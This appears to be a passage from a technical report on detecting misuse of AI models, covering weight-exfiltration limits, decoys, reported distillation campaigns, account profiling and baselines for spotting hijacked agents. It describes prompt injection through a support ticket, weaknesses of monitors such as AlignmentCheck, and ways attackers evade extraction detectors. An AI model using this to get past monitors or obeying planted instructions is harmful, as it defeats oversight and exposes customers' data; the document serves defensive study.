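The February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* lists the bandwidth control again, now for "multi-terabyte" weights, and says it makes theft slower and easier to detect. The control was still listed in August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's latest report. In the August list, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without showing which six. The 2025 and February 2026 descriptions don't give the bandwidth limit, so outsiders can't work out how many days it would delay a theft. Anthropic also says its standard is not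 meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers with new kinds of attack.

A developer cannot limit the data its servers send out to less than its customers need. Ryan Greenblatt proposed such limits in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He predicted that a top model's servers would send out, over its lifetime, at most a few orders of magnitude more data than the model's own size. In *Text compression can help secure model weights*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues estimate very roughly that OpenAI produces 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is also about 1 TB. With those figures, a limit equal to normal traffic would delay a thief by only a day.

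That calculation assumes the thief uses the whole connection, which would make every customer's request fail, and somebody would notice. A careful thief uses only the spare capacity. If the company above sends 200 GB of text a day and sets a limit of 400 GB, the thief can take 200 GB a day and finish in five days.

Rinberg and colleagues suggest compressing the text before it leaves, because text compresses much better than weights. On collections of real chatbot conversations, their best lossless method reduced the text to about a tenth of its size. The company could then send 20 GB a day under a limit of 40 GB, and the thief would need 50 days. The method requires a language model to compress and decompress every reply, so the company would have to pay for extra computing.

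Bandwidth limits do little for research secrets, which RAND notes can leak even through a glance at a screen.

### Decoy credentials and files

A decoy is a key, file or record that looks valuable but has no legitimate use. The company might leave a fake database password in a configuration file, put a plausibly named file beside the real weights, or create records for customers who don't exist. The rule then only has to check whether something used the decoy. Anthropic's 2025 report includes honeypots (decoy systems) among its monitoring measures.

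The false-positive rate is low because nobody has a reason to touch a decoy during normal work. If the support agent, which takes 40 million steps a day, accidentally looked up a fake customer once a week, the rate would be one in 280 million steps. Accidents usually come from backup programs, search indexers and security scanners, which open every file they find. For a fake password, the company can avoid most of these false alarms by alerting only when something tries to log in with it.

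A coding agent that can't reach a database may try any password it finds, triggering an alert with no attacker involved. The alert is still useful because the agent was seeking access that nobody gave it.

Recall depends on how many records the attacker reads. Suppose the company has 2,000,000 customer records and 200 of them are fake. A hijacked session that looks up one record at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a fake, so ten such sessions a day would set off the alert about once in 1,000 days. A thief who copies 50,000 records at random has a 99.3% chance of hitting at least one fake. An attacker who looks up only a particular customer's record won't set off the alert.

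### Techniques that also occur in harmless use

Most of what an attacker does on a computer looks ordinary. For example, an attacker may compress files before stealing them, but a coding agent may do the same to archive them. Cunningham and Feffer (2026), in *Context to Confidence*, call a technique ambiguous when the activity a defender can normally observe isn't enough to show whether the intent is malicious.

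Work for MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense uses three kinds of context to distinguish malicious actions from harmless ones. Peripheral context includes who acted and when. Chain-level context is what happened before and after the action. Technique-level context is the detail of the action itself, such as which files were archived. If an AI agent read 500 customer records, compressed them and then contacted a new address, the chain is suspicious even though compressing files is not.

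The Center's minimum telemetry for a technique is the smallest set of logs and fields that can distinguish harmful from harmless use. Each log also has to be detailed, prompt and reliable enough to be worth its cost. To find candidates, Cunningham and Feffer started from ATT&CK's list of relevant data, matched it to actual logs and checked which of those logs public rule collections already use.

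The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Telemetry Confidence Scoring* then ranks the logs by adding up scores on six metrics, with cost as an optional seventh. Fidelity runs from 1 to 4 and the others from 1 to 5. The invented scores below show how the support company might rate two logs for the compressed-files example.

| Metric | What it measures | Tool calls | Network flows |
|---|---|---|---|
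| Fidelity | Detail in each record | 4 | 2 |
| Noise | Higher means fewer events | 2 | 1 |
| Timeliness | Speed of arrival | 4 | 3 |
| Context | Help in judging intent | 4 | 2 |
| Coverage | Share of variants it can show | 3 | 2 |
| Robustness | Difficulty of evading it | 2 | 4 |
| Total | | 19 | 14 |

The tool-call log has the highest total score, so the company should collect it first. But it scores low on robustness, and its good timeliness won't help against an attacker who can get around it. The company should therefore consider robustness separately from the total and keep the network flows as a check.

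The rubric also helps with writing conditions. It gives the lowest robustness score to process names and command arguments, which an attacker can easily change, and the highest to events in the operating system's kernel that the attack can hardly avoid causing. In the Center's worked example on tasks that an attacker schedules to run later, changes to files and settings score higher than a general log of new processes because they show the new task whichever program created it.

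Seven companies, including Microsoft and Citigroup, took part in the project and tested the scoring. Cunningham and Feffer still ask users to report how their false positives and missed attacks change. The scores are therefore a sensible way to decide what to collect, but they don't predict how many attacks a rule will catch.

### What rules would have caught in stolen-access cases

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key. They used the key to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip. The route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview had been reachable for about two. Anthropic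 shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and says nobody took weights or customer data.

The network check in the stolen-key rule might have missed this because, according to ai.rud.is, the access ran through the contractors' own environment. The model check would have raised an alert at the first request to Mythos Preview if somebody had listed which models the key was for. Since containment took 90 minutes and discovery took weeks, an earlier alert would have helped far more than a faster response.

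SiliconANGLE (2026) describes unauthorised access to Mythos Preview that may be the same event. Members of an online forum reportedly got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor, and found the model using details from a data breach at another company, Mercor. They then used it regularly. If several people shared one credential, a rule that flags a credential used on two distant networks within an hour might have caught them.

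According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's account or stolen key to attack that customer's own systems, data, staff or clients. It caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. Partly for this reason, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days.

### Where rules stop working

A rule detects only what its author foresaw, and attackers can now adapt quickly to the rules they run into. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI-assisted workflow automatically rebuilt and redeployed its tools whenever security products detected them. A rule that matches a known tool's name or file hash would be useless after the first rebuild. The three rules above should last longer because they detect actions the attacker has to take with any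 tool, such as moving the weights out of the network.

Having a rule for every technique in the catalogue also doesn't guarantee good detection, because one technique can have many variants and a rule may catch only one of them. In a case study of 144 public rules for Windows logs, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense found that matching rules to ATT&CK techniques doesn't show the depth or quality of detection. Sundar adds that attackers can easily evade many existing rules.

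Rules can also fail without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting at Anthropic left about 50,000 contractors without the filters that block biological misuse, according to ai.rud.is. The same setting switched off the log of what those filters would have flagged, so nobody saw a sudden drop in alerts. Anthropic later reviewed the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. Testing every rule daily, not only after upgrades, would help a company notice such a gap.

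The hardest cases are those in which an agent takes only permitted actions. Suppose the support agent is allowed to read the current customer's record, save useful notes to a shared help page and answer questions from that page. In one session it saves a note that includes a customer's phone number, and in the next it reads the note to a stranger. Each step is permitted, and none of the three rules would raise an alert.

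Once the company has seen this happen, it can write a rule against personal details on the help page, but it can't write a rule for every combination in advance. With 12 tools there are 20,736 possible sequences of four calls, even ignoring what the agent puts into each call, and nearly all of them are harmless. Companies already have this problem with their own staff. Sundar mentions dozens of sequences in which malicious insiders used only techniques that looked benign.

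## Finding abusive accounts by their behaviour

A customer can misuse a model while making only requests that no rule forbids. To detect this, the company has to look at the account's history, compare it with other accounts and check whether several accounts are being used together.

### Why a history helps

Suppose ordinary customers ask about somebody else's address in 2% of their sessions with the support company, for example because a parcel went to a relative. A caller collecting strangers' addresses asks about them in 10% of his sessions and asks ordinary questions in the rest. One account in 10,000 belongs to such a caller.

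When the company sees one of these sessions, the odds that the account is abusive rise fivefold, to about 1 in 2,000. That is far too little to act on. But if 10 of an account's 100 sessions ask about someone else's address, the odds rise by a factor of

(0.10/0.02)¹⁰ × (0.90/0.98)⁹⁰ ≈ 4,600

and the probability of abuse is about 31%. With 20 such sessions out of 200, it is over 99.9%.

This calculation assumes that sessions are independent and that all honest customers behave alike, which they don't. A shop that sends gifts asks about other people's addresses all day and would look abusive. The company should therefore compare each account with those of similar customers, and an analyst should read some of an account's sessions before closing it.

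### The account profile

A profile is a set of measurements that the company recalculates for each account every day or week. A suspicious value in any one measurement can have a harmless explanation, so the company needs several measurements.

| Feature | What to measure | Possible sign of abuse | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Requests and tokens per day | Thousands of requests on the first day | A product launch |
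| Timing | Active hours, gaps between requests | Evenly spaced requests all night | A scheduled job |
| Topic spread | Share of requests on each topic | Nearly every request targets one skill | A specialist firm |
| Payment and network links | Cards, devices and addresses shared with other accounts | Forty accounts use one card | An employer pays for its staff |
| Similarity | Wording shared with other accounts | Hundreds of accounts send the same long instruction | A popular template |

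The company can measure an account's topic spread by its entropy, *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of the account's requests on topic *i*. An account that divides its requests evenly among eight topics scores 3 bits, and one that asks about a single topic scores 0. The company can sort requests into topics with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

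A new account has no history, so the company can only compare it with other new accounts. The company can also compare an older account with its own past, which helps when someone steals a customer's key. Profiling a single agent requires other features, such as the order of its tool calls.

### Grouping accounts

Someone can get around a limit on each account by opening many accounts. To find these accounts, the company can link any two that share a payment card, a device or a recovery address. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares a device with C, all three fall into one group, even though A and C share none of these details.

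One bad link can group thousands of unrelated accounts together. Students at a university may share a network address, for instance, so the company should give a link less weight when many accounts share the same attribute. A careful attacker avoids strong links, such as a shared payment card, by paying for each account with a different card.

The company can then look for accounts that behave alike, but some will do so by chance. With 200,000 active accounts there are about 20 billion pairs, so even if only one pair in a million matches by chance, the company gets 20,000 false links. It can remove most of these by requiring two different kinds of evidence, such as similar wording and bursts of activity in the same minutes. To save computing time, it can compare only accounts that already share something unusual, such as a rare phrase.

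### Model extraction and an early detector

Model extraction means copying a model by sending it many requests and training another model on the answers. For language models this is usually called distillation. Developers also use distillation legitimately, to make small, cheap versions of their own models. *DistillGuard* (2026) points out that a provider can't tell a single distillation request from a legitimate one.

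Early research dealt with image classifiers. Attackers typically started with a few real images and altered them step by step to explore how the model divided its classes. This made the distances between their images unusually regular. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) introduced a detector that checks each client's queries for this regularity.

For each new image, PRADA finds the distance to the nearest earlier image that the model put in the same class. To save memory, it compares the new image with only a selection of the earlier ones. Juuti and colleagues expected honest clients' distances to roughly follow a normal distribution and attackers' distances to bunch around a few values. Once PRADA has more than 100 distances, it drops the extreme values and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic *W*, which is close to 1 for normally distributed numbers. It raises an alarm if *W*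 falls below a threshold.

On a model that reads handwritten digits, PRADA caught all three attacks with no false alarms, two of them within 130 queries and the third after 5,560. On a model that reads traffic signs, the threshold that gave no false alarms missed one of four attacks. A stricter threshold caught all four with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but that rate excludes one kind of honest client that set off many false alarms, a car that sends a series of photographs as it approaches a sign.

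The honest clients were simulated, mostly by drawing images at random from a dataset, so the low false-positive rates may not hold for real customers. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that PRADA perhaps can't be reliably deployed everywhere, and estimate that an attacker who knew the method could avoid it by sending three to ten times as many extra queries.

PRADA detects only one way of choosing queries, so it can miss an attacker who copies a model with queries chosen differently. *D-ADD* (2025) explains that PRADA suits attacks that mix real and synthetic images but is insensitive to later kinds. In *ES Attack* (2020), PRADA flagged none of 300,000 synthetic images. PRADA also assumes that each account belongs entirely to either an honest user or an attacker. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) finds that such assumptions don't carry over directly to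 text requests. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) notes that an attacker can also divide the work among many accounts that each look harmless.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of large-scale distillation attacks. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Fortune (2026) reported these claims as allegations.

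Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used proxy services, which open accounts elsewhere and resell access. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic gives an example, similar to the prompts it saw, in which the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. An honest analyst might write the same prompt, but it became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

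In DeepSeek's case, the accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Moonshot used several types of account and several routes to the model, which made it harder to link the accounts. Anthropic says it identified the developers through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A sudden switch like this by many accounts could be a useful signal.

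Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Google's Gemini model write out its full reasoning. The range of questions suggested that someone wanted to reproduce this reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time, but doesn't say how many accounts were involved, how long the campaign lasted or which signal exposed it.

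In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. The largest, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, produced over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Alibaba's system added the same prompt to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. One pool of nearly 5,000 accounts hid by using home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned that pool, the traffic quickly moved to a second one. A provider that bans only some of the accounts in a group may therefore gain little time.

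The number of requests per account varied enormously between campaigns. The last column below divides Anthropic's figures.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million in a day | Over 3,500 | Up to about 860 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 in 20 days | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | Almost 300,000 in 10 days | 5,380 | About 6 |

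A limit on daily volume might catch the accounts in the first row but not those in the last, because many honest customers send more than six requests a day. Moonshot was also forwarding questions from its own customers, who thought they were using Moonshot's model, so the text of the requests came from ordinary users. That leaves links between accounts as the main sign of abuse. Anthropic looks for accounts that belong to proxy networks, tries to trace them to one organisation and can require suspicious customers to prove their identity.

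Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, since it competes with the companies it names. Its reports don't contain the account records that an outsider would need to check the attributions. They also omit the alert thresholds, how many honest customers the detectors flagged and, for most campaigns, how long the activity ran before anyone noticed. The reports are good evidence that groups of accounts can be found, but readers can't use them to estimate how many groups go unnoticed.

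### Finding a group from its requests alone

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested how much a provider can learn if the attacker has hidden every payment and network link. The experiment used WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and treated each network address as an account. Khilar added 50 accounts, each sending only as many requests as a typical user. Together they sent about 1,640 requests a week, many of them from collections of training questions.

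The detector summarises the topics of each account's requests and subtracts the pattern of ordinary traffic from the previous four weeks. It then looks for a group of accounts that differ from ordinary traffic in the same direction. In the most robust version, every account's difference counts equally, so one unusual user can't dominate the result. The detector raises an alarm if the group scores higher than almost all of the highest-scoring groups from past weeks.

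Khilar fixed the design, then ran it on 17 later weeks that had not been used to choose it. Three versions of the detector caught the simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. Monitors that scored accounts one at a time had caught almost nothing in the earlier weeks. When half of each account's requests were ordinary, only the most robust version remained useful, catching the campaign in 50% to 96% of weeks, depending on the setting.

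Honest users also act together, which limits any detector of this kind. Hundreds of students may ask about the same problems before a deadline. Suppose a harmless group that behaves exactly like the attackers appears in a fraction *π* of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in a fraction *α* of weeks. Khilar shows that no detector can catch the campaign in more than a fraction *α/π* of weeks. If *α* is 1% and *π* is 20%, the limit is 5%. In one test, an honest team that ran a standard set of mathematics questions through three or ten accounts set off the alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as the distillers did.

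The attackers were also unrealistically easy to find, because they made up 14% to 50% of the accounts. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 attackers would be 0.05%. When attackers made up 2.5% or less of the accounts, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near the intended rate. Relayed customer requests like Moonshot's may be undetectable from text alone, although Khilar did not simulate them.

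The method looks more useful for extending a group that a provider has already partly found. When given 30% of a campaign's accounts, it recovered 96% to 100% of the whole campaign, though the test used ideal thresholds and assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size. The support company could start with accounts that share a payment card, search for others with similar requests and give the list to an analyst. It should also keep an older, fixed copy of its reference data, because a campaign that grows slowly can become part of what the detector treats as normal.

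Khilar also proposes an active test, in which the provider slows down a suspected group of accounts at randomly chosen times and watches whether the work moves to other accounts. In simulations, the test flagged campaigns that moved their work in every run, but it also flagged honest teams with automatic backup accounts in 82% to 98% of runs. It also slows down any innocent customers in the group, so a provider would probably want strong evidence before using it.

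### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

A company that has found abusive accounts still has to decide which to investigate first. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied this question in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, using 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to map to the ATT&CK catalogue.

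For each account, they wrote a summary of the activity and extracted the techniques it described. This gave 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics. Developing malware was the most common activity, with 560 accounts. Only 54 used Claude for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine to others in the same network.

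They then gave each account a score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), by adding three parts.

| Part | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear intent, technical skill, intelligence about the actor, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could help, and how easily the interface allows automation |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or possible consequences, as judged by classifiers and investigators |

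Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any one makes the result zero. Guru and colleagues wanted a score that would still work when one part was missing or unclear. Suppose someone uses Claude to write working malware, but investigators know of no victim, and the parts score 30, 30 and 0. The product is 0 but the sum is 60, so the sum can still draw attention to the case before the malware harms anyone. A sum also helps when a beginner with no bad intent accidentally produces a dangerous exploit.

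The researchers acknowledge that because the score is a sum of three parts, it can't be read as the probability that an attack will succeed. A determined criminal with a weak tool might also get the same total as a beginner with a powerful one, so an analyst should see the three parts as well as the sum.

The number of techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its score (*r* = 0.27). In a simple linear model, the count would explain only about 7% of the variation in scores. The median account used 16 techniques. One espionage group that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's high score to how it connected Claude to attack tools and let it carry out many steps on its own.

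Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used it averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for all 832. This seems plausible, since someone moving through a network has already broken into it, whereas someone writing malware may never deploy it. A company that can't investigate every account might reasonably start with those that show lateral movement.

### What the study cannot measure

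The gap of nearly ten points is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the researchers who measured it also designed the score. They gave lateral movement one of the highest risk weights, so accounts that use it would tend to score higher even if they did no more harm than others. They checked for this circularity with technical skill by removing it from the score, and the ranking hardly changed, but they don't report the same check for lateral movement. They also give no standard deviation for the two averages, so a reader can't tell how much the groups overlap.

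The way accounts entered the sample may also make the correlation between technique count and risk look weaker than it is among all abusive accounts. If Anthropic tends to notice accounts that either use many techniques or do something severe, it would miss many mild accounts that use few techniques. The accounts in the sample with few techniques would then be mostly severe cases.

All 832 accounts had already been caught, so the study can't measure recall. A rule that flagged lateral movement would catch 54 of them, or 6.5%, but nobody knows what share of the accounts missed by Anthropic it would catch. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company finds suspicious activity through its own detection tools, its enforcement team, partners and public sources. Abusers whom none of these noticed aren't in the data. For the same reason, the rise in the share of accounts of medium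 or higher risk, from 33% to 56% between the two halves of the year, is hard to use in a forecast.

The study has no harmless accounts for comparison, so the false-positive rate also can't be calculated from it. Professional security testers use lateral movement too, with their clients' permission. If a provider had a million harmless accounts and 0.1% of them did such testing, the rule would flag 1,000 harmless accounts along with the 54 abusive ones, and its precision would be about 5%. The real precision could be much higher or lower.

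Anthropic has since expanded its detectors to look for techniques associated with high scores. That is a sensible use of the results, but it will affect later studies of the same kind. Those techniques will probably become more common among banned accounts simply because Anthropic is looking for them.

A provider could estimate false positives itself by having analysts review a random sample of accounts without telling them which ones the detector flagged. This wouldn't help much in estimating recall, because abuse is so rare that the sample would probably contain none.

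The provider could estimate the detector's recall using abusive accounts it learned about from outside sources. Suppose partners report 40 abusive accounts and the detector had already flagged 24 of them. Its recall is then roughly 60%, and if it has found 300 abusive accounts in total, there are probably about 500. This estimate assumes that partners and the detector find abuse independently. If both mostly catch careless attackers, the true recall is lower.

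## Learning what an agent normally does

To detect a hijacked session, the support company has to learn which steps the agent usually takes and compare each new session with them. Account profiles can't identify the hijacked session, because every session runs on the same agent and the customer who opened it may be innocent.

### Building the baseline

The company first chooses whether the baseline describes a single agent, all agents in one role, or one type of task. Suppose the support agent looks up a customer record in 60% of all sessions but in only 0.1% of those about opening hours. A lookup during a question about opening hours would seem ordinary against a single baseline for all sessions, but unusual against a baseline for that type of question. The drawback of separate baselines is that each is built from fewer sessions. The company should sort sessions by the customer's opening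 message, because a hijacked agent's later steps could put a session in the wrong group.

Next, the company collects traces and removes confirmed attacks, load tests and outages. Some unnoticed hijacked sessions will remain, and the damage they do depends on the method. If ten sessions in a million contain the same strange sequence, a probabilistic model gives it a probability of 1 in 100,000, which is still low enough to flag. A method that accepts every sequence found in the traces will let that attack through.

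An engineer then turns each trace into features that a program can compare, such as the order of the tools, the number of records opened and the length of the results. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, warns that records with the same structure may not mean the same thing. For example, one framework may log three attempts at a database query as three steps and another as one. The company has to reconcile such differences before it pools the traces.

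The program fits a baseline model to most of the clean sessions. The company holds back the rest to see how high harmless sessions score, so that it can set an alert threshold. After every change to the agent's model, instructions or tools, the company has to collect new traces and fit the baseline again.

### A transition model worked by hand

One of the simplest baselines is a transition model, which gives the probability of each next step given the current one. The company can estimate these probabilities by counting. Suppose it counts the steps in clean sessions about refunds and gets these figures.

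| Current step | Next step | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Search tickets | Look up a record | 0.9 |
| Search tickets | Anything else | 0.1 |
| Look up a record | Reply | 0.95 |
| Look up a record | Search documents | 0.039 |
| Look up a record | Save a note to the help page | 0.01 |
| Look up a record | Look up another record | 0.001 |

In an ordinary session, the agent searches the tickets, looks up a record and replies. The probability of these two transitions is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The program takes the negative natural logarithm, so that unlikely sessions get high scores and each transition contributes its own share:

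−ln 0.9 − ln 0.95 = 0.105 + 0.051 ≈ 0.16

In another session, the agent searches the tickets, looks up a record, looks up a second record and saves a note. The transitions have probabilities 0.9, 0.001 and 0.01, and the score is

−ln 0.9 − ln 0.001 − ln 0.01 = 0.105 + 6.908 + 4.605 ≈ 11.6

Nearly all of it comes from the second lookup and the note, so the analyst knows where to start reading.

These totals aren't comparable between sessions of different lengths. A harmless session with 110 transitions, each of probability 0.9, also scores 11.6. Dividing by the number of transitions corrects this, giving 0.08 for the ordinary session, 3.9 for the suspicious one and 0.11 for the long one.

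But an average can hide a short attack inside a long session. If the same two unlikely transitions follow 98 ordinary ones, the average is only 0.22. A short harmless session in which the agent searches the documents after the lookup could easily average more than 1. The program can avoid this by using the highest average over any three consecutive transitions, which in this example is 3.9 however long the session is. A long session is more likely to contain an odd stretch, so the company should still compare it with harmless sessions of similar length.

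To raise an alert before the session ends, the program can keep a running total. After each transition with probability *p*, it adds −ln *p*, subtracts a fixed allowance *k* and resets the total to zero if it has become negative:

*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ₋₁* − ln *pₜ* − *k*)

With *k* = 1, the total stays at zero through any number of ordinary steps, rises to 5.9 at the second lookup and reaches 9.5 at the note. Statisticians call this running total a CUSUM, short for cumulative sum.

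A transition that never occurred in the training data would have probability zero and an infinite score, so the usual fix is to add one to every count. If the agent has 12 tools and the data contain 10,000 steps taken after a lookup, an unseen transition from a lookup gets a probability of 1 in 10,012 and adds 9.2 to the score. Every use of a new tool will therefore look alarming until the company refits the baseline.

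The transition model also misses the hijacking in which ticket 88417 made the agent open record 9003, because the agent used its normal tools in the normal order and only the record was wrong. The agent searched the tickets and looked up one record. If it then replied, the session scores 0.16, the same as a legitimate one.

### What the main methods need and miss

Other methods use more of the trace, which costs more to collect and to process.

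| Method | What it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | The order of tool calls in clean sessions | The usual tools applied to the wrong record |
| Provenance graph | The inputs and results of each call | A harmful action that follows a familiar path |
| Check against a plan | A plan written before the agent reads untrusted text | Planned tools with harmful arguments |
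| Content classifier | The full text of calls, usually with labelled attacks | Attacks unlike those in its training data |
| Language model as judge | The customer's request, the agent's actions and a model call for each check | False data that looks plausible |

Sequence models include the transition model and neural networks that use more than the current step. These networks help when a step is suspicious only because of something much earlier, but they need more data than the transition model.

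A provenance graph records which tool results led to which later calls. For the hijacked session, it would link the text of ticket 88417 to the lookup of record 9003. The program can then check that link, but the link alone doesn't prove an attack, because agents often get a number from one tool and use it in another.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector of this kind that uses only the tool calls recorded at a gateway. It arranges the tools into levels by the order in which the agent normally calls them, then splits each trace into short paths. For example, a clinic agent that refers one patient to both orthopaedics and psychiatry produces two paths. A language model then summarises when each path is appropriate, such as knee or arm pain for orthopaedics. The detector raises an alert if a new trace contains an unfamiliar path or a familiar path whose conditions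 aren't met.

TraceAegis was tested on a simulated clinic agent and a simulated procurement agent, with 1,300 harmless and 300 abnormal traces for each. Half of the abnormal traces used new sequences of tools, and the other half used familiar sequences in which something else was wrong. For comparison, five language models judged the traces without the learned baseline. The measure was F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

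With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis scored 0.965 on the clinic agent and 0.932 on the procurement agent, compared with 0.850 and 0.842 for DeepSeek-V3 alone. The baseline helped most with the familiar sequences from the clinic, where it raised the number of anomalies caught from 113 to 148 out of 150. But the method depends heavily on the model it uses. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, TraceAegis scored only 0.739 on the procurement agent.

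The reported figures fit a test on equal numbers of harmless and abnormal traces. They imply that about 10 of 300 harmless clinic traces raised an alert with DeepSeek-V3. At that rate, the support company would get about 33,000 false alerts a day. Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis while a technology company was testing attacks on its own agent, and it caught 132 of 140 planted changes to the agent's workflow. One such change made the agent write its report before running the verification step. The result is good evidence of recall on those planted changes, but it doesn't give a false-positive rate for the company's ordinary work.

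TraceAegis keeps every relationship it learns between tools. If the support company starts requiring an identity check before each lookup, the old path without the check still counts as normal until the company rebuilds the baseline from newer traces.

A simpler method is to have the agent list the tools it intends to use, then compare that list with the tools it calls. Toruk describes a platform that reports unplanned and missing tools for each session and flags web addresses that differ by one or two characters from a trusted one. The benchmark published with the platform measures how well models complete tasks, so it gives no detection rate for either check.

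The plan has to be fixed before the agent reads any tickets, because otherwise an instruction in a ticket could change the plan as well as the action. But agents that haven't been compromised also revise their plans when a search returns nothing, so a strict check would produce false alarms on difficult questions. The check would not flag the lookup of record 9003, because looking up a record was part of the plan.

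### Reading the content of tool calls

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much using the text of tool calls improves a detector. The main data came from a public benchmark with 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions across 80 tasks. Zavrak trained the detectors on 70% of the tasks, used 10% to decide when to stop training and tested on the remaining 20%, so no task appeared in both training and test.

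The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A neural network given only the tool's name, the length of its response and a fingerprint of its arguments reached 0.640. With the text of the arguments and responses, it reached 0.917. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, reached 0.975 on the same kind of text features, so having the text seems to matter more than using an elaborate model.

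This fits the attacks in the benchmark, which mostly changed what the tools received or returned rather than which tools the agent called. When only the arguments changed, as with a substituted record number, the neural network caught 37% of attacks, although that figure comes from only 57 sessions. A general-purpose text model treats a new record number much like any other number. The support company would do better to check whether the record belongs to the customer in the session.

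Zavrak's classifiers learn from labelled attacks, so they aren't strictly baselines. Zavrak also tried training a network on harmless sessions first, hoping it would then need fewer labels. With 5% of the labels, this network scored 0.556, while one trained only on the labelled sessions scored 0.707. A company with few confirmed attacks therefore can't count on harmless traffic to make up for the shortage.

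Another weakness of the benchmark is that its attacks all targeted one language model, whereas its harmless sessions came from eight. A classifier could therefore score well partly by recognising how that model writes. On ATBench, a second benchmark with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best classifier reached only 0.784.

A language model can judge an agent's actions without being trained on attacks. The best-tested example is AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta's LlamaFirewall. It gives a model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and prompts it to check whether the latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set. AlignmentCheck leaves out the results of tool calls, so text an attacker plants in them can't hijack the judge. But without those results, the judge also wouldn't detect that record 9003 came from a ticket.

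In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) ran AlignmentCheck on recorded sessions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text tries to hijack agents. AlignmentCheck reached an AUROC of 0.930, but with an open model as the judge, more than nine in ten of its alerts would be false if one session in 50 were hijacked.

Judges are also slow and expensive. If the support company spent 2,000 tokens checking each of its 40 million daily steps, at an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens, it would pay $8,000 a day. A cheaper model could pass only the most unusual 1% of steps to the judge, cutting the judge's cost to $80 a day. However, the judge would never check an attack that the cheaper model missed. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) explores a similar combination of structured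 checks and a language model, aiming to use fewer tokens without losing accuracy.

### How shared templates inflate scores

Researchers often create attacks from templates, which makes a detector look better than it is. Suppose a researcher writes 20 malicious instructions and fills in 50 different customer numbers in each, making 1,000 attacks. If she randomly assigns 80% of them to training, each instruction appears about 40 times in training and 10 times in the test. A detector that memorises the 20 instructions will catch every attack in the test but may miss an attack worded differently. To avoid this, she should train on the attacks from 16 instructions and test on those from the other four.

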